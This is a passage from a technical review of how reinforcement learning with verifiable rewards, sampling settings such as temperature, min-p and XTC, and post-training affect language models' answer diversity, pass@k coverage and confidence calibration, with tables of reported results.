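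The other piece of evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text high probability. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems and computed the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The RLVR model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they looked like text the base model would readily produce.

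A sample of two problems is small, and averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, it will almost never write that answer, but the token raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When the researchers raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions, increased coverage. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k.

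### Lucky guesses, chance and token limits

When k is large, a model can score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RLVR model did so for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had valid derivations for 5 out of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 out of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

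Chance is harder to rule out. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers. Yang's test requires the RLVR model to be significantly ahead at one k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing every k at once. Four of the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used appeared to cross their base models between k = 25 and k = 74 on a set of 1,000 problems. Three of these crossings were not significant, and the fourth was significant only before correcting for the number of models tested. But the test often misses real crossings. In one comparison with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, it had only a 14% chance of detecting a crossing of the estimated size.

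The token limit also affects the result, because an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of DeepScaleR's, and the curves did not cross. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, and the crossing became significant at 32,000, so the shorter limits had hidden a real loss of coverage. In programming, a 2,000-token limit had the opposite effect. It cut off more of the RLVR models' answers than the starting model's, so they scored below it at every k.

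For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, and drew 128 answers per problem with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The last two columns of the table count problems that only one of the two models solved within 128 attempts. The final column is calculated from Yang's other figures.

| RLVR model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Only starting model | Only RLVR model |
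|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The crossings were significant for the two smaller models, and neither larger model showed a significant loss. ProRL bears on the objection that earlier training runs were too short, because its developers trained it for much longer and on varied tasks. They reported that this extended what it could solve, but in Yang's test it still lost three times as many problems as it gained.

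Efforts to preserve entropy do not explain the difference between these models. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* notes that ProRL's developers used a higher upper clipping limit and a KL penalty to keep entropy stable. Skywork's developers also tried to preserve entropy, using adaptive entropy control, but their model showed roughly no net gain or loss.

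Coverage fell because the RLVR models kept giving the same wrong answers to a few problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the 33 problems that each smaller model lost, a single wrong answer made up more than half of all attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models still solved. In one case, an RLVR model worked out the step that leads to the right answer, expressed doubt about it, and returned to its mistake. It gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts. ProRL rarely recovered even when Yang gave it the start of a correct solution to a problem it had lost. It finished 2.3% of these solutions correctly when given the first 2,048 tokens, and 17% when given the first 4,096.

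### Does RLVR reach new problems?

RLVR models do solve some problems that their base models failed in hundreds of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had never solved in 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so total coverage fell. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for GRPO. The trained model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%.

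These gains don't prove that the models acquired new abilities. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% (the 95% upper limit), so training may have made a rare solution common. Sampling alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a model gives every text some probability.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing skills more reliable can produce new capabilities. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. The model can do every step, but it is practically unable to solve the whole problem. It succeeds in 0.08% of attempts and has only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 12% of attempts.

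With ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems solvable. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the hardest ones, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model, and then ran GRPO on problems chosen by difficulty. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models and 10.3 points higher than for models trained with ordinary RLVR. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and the trained models solved 226 of these. They failed on only 38 that the starting models had solved.

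This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the comparison has no model that received the teacher's solutions without GRPO. The starting scores are also oddly low. Qwen3-8B scored 20% on MATH500, although Zhang and colleagues measured 59% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Some of the gain may therefore come from completing answers and formatting them as expected. The paper also gives two different pass@1 figures for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

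*Rewarding the Unlikely*, a 2025 paper by He, Fried and Welleck, proposes a remedy within reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues summarise it as warning that GRPO only sharpens a model's distribution unless training gives enough weight to rare correct solutions.

Whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities was still disputed in 2026. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says it "remains debated". *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptics, finding that RLVR changed models' final output distribution but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What Broke & Why* reaches the same view from a run on Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop that would amount to one problem on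 a 30-problem test.

The measurements show that RLVR reduces coverage in some models, usually by a few points, with no measurable loss in others. This is a narrower conclusion than either side draws. The claim that RLVR cannot take a model beyond the capabilities of its base model is unproven. All of these tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Training for several attempts

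Developers can also train for coverage directly. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 16, this multiplier is about 14 when p is 0.01 but only 0.0005 when p is 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that most updates in ordinary RLVR do little for coverage because they go to problems that several attempts would already solve. These updates still sharpen the distribution. In their runs, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

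Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), estimates the multiplier from eight attempts and uses it to weight each problem. With the k of 16 used in training, the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. The method skips problems with four or more successes. Unlike GRPO, it learns from groups in which every attempt fails, by making the sampled wrong answers less probable. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

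| Training | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG loses one or two points of pass@1 but keeps the base model's coverage. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems. BBG also reduces the weight of positive rewards, but training with that change alone lost coverage on three of the four benchmarks. Stopping that training after 5 epochs instead of 20 recovered much of the lost coverage.

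For any single problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 times a multiplier that is larger for harder problems. Training for pass@k therefore moves effort from easy problems to hard ones, but it does not encourage a model to keep several different solutions to the same problem. Developers who want several solutions can try to preserve entropy during training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that doing this by adjusting the clipping limits improved pass@k.

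The same idea leads to a form of supervised fine-tuning that limits confidence. Ordinary SFT minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the reference answer, and so keeps pushing p towards 1. To train for k attempts, a developer can minimise −log(1 − (1 − p)^k) instead. This multiplies the usual gradient by

k p (1 − p)^(k−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

With k = 16, the factor is 0.93 when p is 0.01, 0.40 when p is 0.1 and 0.0002 when p is 0.5. Training on an answer almost stops once 16 attempts will probably include it, which leaves some probability for other answers. A model is so unlikely to reproduce a long worked solution exactly that the factor stays near 1, so the limit has to apply to something shorter, such as the final answer or a single step.

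Whether ordinary SFT reduces coverage seems to depend on the model and the data. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) studied a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Yue and colleagues report that the paper found pass@k deteriorated quickly and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

Yang found the reverse after training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and testing it with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. SFT on reference solutions to 1,405 problems reduced the average number of different final answers per problem from 18.2 to 8.6, while four versions of GRPO reduced it to between 4.0 and 4.4. On 3,000 new problems, the SFT model solved 24 more than the base model, and the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer. SFT increased coverage despite reducing variety, presumably because most of the answers it removed were wrong.

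### When extra attempts are usable

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user still has to find the correct one. Reliable tests can identify it for a program, and a reliable formal checker can for a proof. Without such a checker, the system has to choose by voting or with an imperfect scorer, which may give a wrong answer the highest score.

Models with the same coverage can perform very differently under voting. In the opening example, model B's pass@16 is over 99% regardless of how its wrong answers are distributed. If they are scattered, a vote over many attempts solves nearly every problem. If model B gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote solves almost none.

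RLVR can therefore help a system that uses majority voting even when it doesn't increase coverage. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an earlier finding that some RLVR models improved pass@1 or majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. Training had made correct answers more prominent among the answers the model was already likely to give. Neither voting nor a checker would help on the problems that Yang's RLVR models could no longer solve, because the right answer no longer appeared among their attempts.

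Even with a perfect checker, which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can make. In Yang's comparison of training methods, one GRPO model was 23 points ahead of the base model on the first attempt. The base model overtook it only after about 180 attempts per problem and led by 0.6 points at 4,096 attempts.

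## Temperature and other sampling settings

Changing a model's temperature takes one line of code and is much cheaper than retraining the model to give more varied answers. A higher temperature always flattens the next-token distribution, but some of the probability it moves goes to tokens that make no sense. Whether sampling settings can restore useful diversity depends on how much of that probability goes to sensible tokens instead.

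### Valid answers and varied answers

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between validity and diversity. Validity is the total probability that a model gives to acceptable answers. Diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers the model gives, divided by the number that exist. If a model asked for a random US state always picks Ohio or Texas, equally often, it has perfect validity but a diversity of 2/50, or 4%. Commercial models also give valid answers with little diversity. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

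Suppose that at one step, one valid token has a probability of 90%, nine other valid tokens have 1% each, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 1%.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine other valid tokens | Invalid tokens | Effective number of valid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% | 5.8 |

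Raising the temperature does even out the valid tokens, but the invalid ones gain faster because there are so many of them.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace the conflict to poor order calibration and poor shape calibration. A model has good order calibration if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it, so when answers are one token long, all valid tokens should be equally probable. (Both differ from whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is covered later.) In the example, the order is perfect and only the shape is wrong, so an operator could keep the top ten tokens and then raise the temperature as far as they liked. If valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, every cutoff either lets in invalid tokens or excludes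 valid ones.

Their tests on 14 models found both faults. To check how well Qwen3.5-35B ranked tokens, they tried different candidates as the next token in a story, had the model finish each version with its most likely tokens, and had a judge model score the results. After the opening "In", the token ranked 201st led to a good story set in Obsidian City, the 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", and the 35,007th began a sound story about Darth Vader's castle. The judge agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, so some of the apparent ranking errors may be the judge's mistakes. Larger models in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families ranked tokens slightly better. But when the cutoff was strict enough for 80% of the kept tokens to be valid, only a small share of all valid continuations was kept, and that share did not rise steadily with model size.

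The researchers then let the model sample for two steps from only the tokens labelled valid, after which it continued normally. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k and 0.25 for both top-p and temperature alone, each at its best setting with at least 80% validity. The spread around these averages was 0.11 to 0.15, so the gain over top-k is uncertain.

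To isolate the shape, they used tasks with a known set of valid answers and a cutoff rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached full validity and full diversity with this rule when naming US states. The model already ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and ordinary cutoffs had failed only because they had no information about where the valid tokens ended. Even this rule fell short when models had to generate random numbers with a constrained sum, which suggests that the ordering was also faulty.

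These losses multiply over an answer. A model that keeps 90% of the possible diversity at each of 50 steps keeps 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, over all 50. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a stricter limit for temperature alone, assuming that valid tokens rank first and that probability falls by a constant ratio from each rank to the next. As validity approaches 100%, the model keeps at most about half the possible diversity at each step that offers a choice, so it keeps at most about 0.1% over ten such steps.

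A tiny share of the valid answers can still be a huge number. If ten tokens are valid at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 valid answers, and 0.5% of them is 5 × 10^47. Long answers will therefore not run out of wordings, but they may lack variety of content, which a share of token sequences does not measure.

### Rising entropy in long texts

Base models have too much entropy in long texts, whereas raising the temperature is a remedy for too little. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as entropy-calibrated if the entropy of its own text equals its log loss on human text. Log loss is the average of −log p over the tokens people wrote, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. Text tends to be incoherent when the model has too much entropy and repetitive when it has too little.

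In one experiment, base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Their log loss on the human versions stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own text rose steadily. This is probably because a model learns from human text but has to continue its own. One odd token puts it in an unfamiliar context, where it is less certain and more likely to produce further odd tokens.

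More training data hardly helps with prose. In a simplified model, Cao and colleagues assume that a text derails when it includes a token seen only once in training. The chance of this falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training examples and α describes how fast word frequencies drop with rank. For prose, α is about 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because more data always brings more rare words. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. The measured exponents were similar, around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, although three datasets are few for testing such a relationship. Cutting the calibration error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data with an exponent of −0.1, and about 2,000 times as much with −0.3.

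The usual way to correct excess entropy is to truncate the distribution or lower the temperature. In Cao and colleagues' tests, temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but increased log loss. The models lost diversity in the sense that they gave less probability to what people had actually written. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and in some of the largest models it lowered entropy too far, to below log loss.

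Cao and colleagues prove that a model's entropy can in principle be calibrated without increasing log loss, provided that accurate predictors of future entropy can be trained. Lowering the temperature uses only each token's own probability, whereas their procedure also estimates how uncertain the model would be about everything that follows, and penalises tokens that lead to high uncertainty. The procedure is not practical to run because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

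*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) offers an approximation called EPIC that looks a limited number of tokens ahead. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(−αH), where H is the expected entropy of the next few tokens and α is a fitted constant (unrelated to the α above). Suppose token A has a probability of 60% and leads to 3 nats of entropy, while token B has 40% and leads to 1 nat. With α at 0.5, A drops to 36% and B rises to 64%. A sampling shortcut lets EPIC compute H for only a few candidates. Ahmed and Singh report better results than top-k, top-p and min-p (a newer truncation rule) on creative writing, summarisation and mathematics. They also say that EPIC avoids repetition, but with a positive α the formula always favours lower future entropy, so it's better suited to preventing incoherence.

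### Less varied than the training data

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) found that models write text that is less varied than their training data. They took short passages from the training data of three open model families, gave each model the first three to five tokens, and compared its next few tokens with the original ones. They measured variety with a score related to the Vendi score. They calculated an entropy from embeddings of the openings and continuations together, subtracted the entropy of the openings alone, and took the exponential.

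| Source of the continuation | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Sampling without truncation | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Most likely token every time | 219 | 176 | 179 |

The gap remained with continuations of up to 64 tokens and with models of about 7 billion parameters. Wu and Farnia also drew ten samples per opening and gave more weight to the unusual ones, but this raised the score by only 3% to 4%.

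Cao and colleagues found too much entropy in base models, and Wu and Farnia found too little. Length explains part of the difference, since the excess entropy builds up over hundreds of tokens. But length cannot explain the whole difference, because the gap Wu and Farnia found widens with length. For OLMo with eight-token openings and no truncation, the gap grew from 23.5 at 16 tokens to 34.4 at 64.

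The rest probably comes from what each study measures. Token entropy covers every possible next token, including thousands of very unlikely ones, while embeddings mostly reflect differences in content. A model can be too uncertain about its next word and still keep writing about the same subjects. The last row of the table shows how much the two measures differ. A model that always takes the most likely token has exactly one continuation for each opening, so its ordinary conditional entropy is zero, yet OLMo scores 219. The scores must therefore partly reflect differences between continuations of similar openings, and they do not count the answers a user could get from one prompt.

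### Temperature and problem solving

Moderate temperatures make little difference to accuracy when a model attempts a problem only once. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. The paper suggests that some randomness helps mathematical reasoning, but its evidence is that temperatures 0.4 and 0.7 each produced one more correct answer than temperature 0.

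Some models become much less accurate at slightly higher temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters on 50 GSM8K problems and 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because more of their attempts ran to the token limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

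Post-training affects how much a model's score falls at higher temperatures. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, which other developers trained from the same base model, lost 19. The limit of 1,024 tokens may account for some of the losses in other models, since OLMo-3-7B reached it in 47% of its attempts even at a temperature of 0.7. It does not account for Llama-3.1's loss, because in a blind check of a sample, every Llama-3.1 answer that hit the limit at 1.3 had degenerated into incoherent text.

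Higher temperatures help more when a system can make many attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 99% of the time. Sixteen attempts then have a 15% chance of including the right answer. A temperature of 1.5, applied to the probabilities of whole answers, raises that chance to 52%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.2%. In real models, a higher temperature also makes invalid text more likely, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw so little gain from it.

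*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tests whether the best temperature also differs from question to question, using about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. It reports that the temperature ranges in which a model solves different questions efficiently typically overlap.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling, proposed by Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) in *Turning Up the Heat*, is meant to make high temperatures usable. It keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction, usually 5% or 10%, of the most likely token's. The cutoff therefore rises with the model's confidence in its top token. In one example, the most likely next word in a sentence about rainbows is "light", with a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4% and raises "sunlight" to 8.1% and "water" to 3.4%. Top-p keeps all three words and others besides.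 Min-p at 10% sets the cutoff at 3.44%, so it keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

Nguyen and colleagues reported higher accuracy, especially at high temperatures. These are their GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 6.2% |

At temperature 1.5, min-p is clearly more accurate than top-p, but its accuracy is about half of what either method reaches at 0.7. Someone who cares only about accuracy would choose 0.7, where top-p scores slightly higher.

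The stronger claim was that min-p gives better and more varied writing. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the human ratings behind it. The original paper had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the total, and had pooled all conditions into one statistical test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons in the setting meant to produce high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. In a second study by min-p's developers, min-p scored highest only in conditions where every method did worse than in other conditions.

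Schaeffer and colleagues also tested models from four families on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, trying the same number of settings for each sampling method. Min-p's best scores were then about the same as the other methods'. With a different prompt format, min-p scored higher than the others on 2 of 12 models.

La Rosa's results explain both sides' findings. On six models that kept their accuracy at higher temperatures, no truncation method clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although with only 50 questions per task, a gain of up to 9 points remains possible. On the models that lost accuracy at higher temperatures, every truncation method helped at 1.3, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation thus recovers some of the accuracy lost at high temperatures, but most operators never set the temperature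 that high. The same applies to *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which reports a method that maintains its performance at a temperature of 3, while the performance of top-k and top-p collapses. La Rosa notes that on GSM8K the methods in that paper perform differently only above a temperature of 2.

### Removing the likeliest tokens

Truncation removes unlikely tokens, so it cannot help when a model has several good options and nearly always takes the most conventional one. *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), short for "exclude top choices", removes likely tokens instead. When at least two tokens have a probability above a threshold such as 10%, it will, at a chosen frequency, remove all of those tokens except the least likely. Applied to three tokens with probabilities of 55%, 20% and 12%, the rule removes the first two and raises the third to 48%.

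In tests on four open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, XTC increased the share of distinct word pairs in creative writing by 11% to 15%. In a blind comparison with 150 raters, 62.3% of preferences on creativity favored XTC, with no loss of fluency. A milder XTC setting lowered accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval by at most 1.7 points, while raising the temperature enough to produce the same diversity lowered it by 8.8 points. Two of XTC's developers also worked on min-p, so an independent replication would be useful.

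XTC improves the distribution only if every token above the threshold is valid. If a factual question has a right answer at 80% and a wrong one at 12%, both above the threshold, XTC removes the right answer whenever it is applied. It suits stories and brainstorming, but an operator would need to switch it off for everything else.

### Who can change the settings

Anyone who runs an open model can use any of these methods, and common inference programs include min-p and XTC. Users of a commercial model can use only the settings its developer exposes. La Rosa found in July 2026 that the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic gave a default temperature of 1.0. The default was 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Mistral suggested 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models. Even when a general reference lists a default, some models,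 including those that reason before answering, may not accept another value. Developers also have a safety reason to care about temperature, because it can affect how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests.

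## Whether confidence matches accuracy

Variation between a model's answers is a useful warning only if it matches how often the model is wrong. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Researchers measure confidence in several ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. These measures can differ widely, since a model can give the same answer in every sample and still write that it is 40% sure.

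### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 15 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

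ECE does not show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average of (q − z)², where q is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always reports 60% scores 0.24, while one that reports 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones scores zero. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected Brier score is

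p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the reported confidence q, and (q − p)² is the penalty when q differs from p. Many researchers also give the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, warn that expected calibration error (ECE) can fall just because accuracy rises. A model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 40% to 63%, its ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.37, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

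### How a right-or-wrong reward hides uncertainty

Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A to a question is right with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.25. If the model gives the answers in those proportions, agreement among its samples is a calibrated measure of confidence, because 40% of the samples are A and A is right 40% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the model's average reward is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. Always answering A would raise the average to 0.40.

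Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards always answering A. All its samples then agree, but it is right only 40% of the time. The entropy of its answers has fallen from 1.08 nats to zero, although training has added no information about which answer is correct.

The token probability of A also rises to 1, and reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model usually commits to an answer while it reasons, so the tokens of the final answer are nearly certain by the time it writes them. Stated confidence could stay at 40%, but the reward doesn't train the model to keep it there. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone doesn't reduce the confidence of a wrong answer.

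Raising the entropy again does not by itself restore calibration. If a calibrated model gives the better of two options a probability of 90%, that option is right 90% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability to 75% without changing how often the option is right, so the model becomes underconfident by 15 percentage points. If the system samples its answers, accuracy also falls, from 82% to 70%.

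Raising the temperature helps when a model is already overconfident. If its top answer has a probability of 99% but is right only 80% of the time, a temperature of 3.3 brings the probability down to 80%. This technique is called temperature scaling, and finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers. A single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident about history and underconfident about arithmetic. It also cannot recover information that training has removed. If the three probabilities in the example have become 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, B and C will be equally likely at every temperature, so the probabilities will no longer show that B was the better alternative.

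### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early example of confidence matching accuracy less closely after post-training. It plotted accuracy against confidence on multiple-choice questions. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, but after post-training they moved well away from it.

Newer open models show the same change. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) reports a severe loss of calibration during post-training. These are its MMLU-Pro results for seven base models and the instruction-tuned versions their developers released.

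| Model | ECE before tuning | ECE after tuning | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | +3.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | +1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | −0.5 |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, so the higher ECE comes almost entirely from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Hu and colleagues found that average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

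RLVR has a more mixed effect. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and measured its confidence on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost equally sure of every answer. ECE, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, still improved because accuracy rose by 11 points. It fell from 0.311 to 0.248 for token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, worsened from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. This decline fits the link that Jin and colleagues found between entropy collapse and poor calibration.

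Ma and colleagues also report a version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins. By definition it cannot exceed the full ECE, but in several of their results the reported value does, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

### Merging a model with its base version

Hu and colleagues recover some of the lost calibration by merging the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. A coefficient λ sets the mixture, with 0 giving the base model and 1 the tuned one. Their main method interpolates along an arc between the two sets of parameters, but interpolating along a straight line gives similar results. Merging needs no further training and can run without a graphics processor.

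Some mixtures are more accurate than either original model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its ECE was 0.065, while the tuned model's was 0.320. On MMLU-Pro, the best mixtures of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models beat the tuned versions by more than four points. Picking the best mixture for each benchmark probably exaggerates these gains, although an even mixture also worked well across benchmarks.

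A merged model loses some of what post-training added. Instruction following gets worse as the share of the base model grows. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity also rises, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stay about the same. Anyone who merges a model this way would need to repeat its safety tests. The method also requires the parameters of both models, so users of commercial models cannot apply it.

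### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward itself. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses how it might be wrong and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

z − (q − z)²

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual reward minus the Brier score of the answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

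p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

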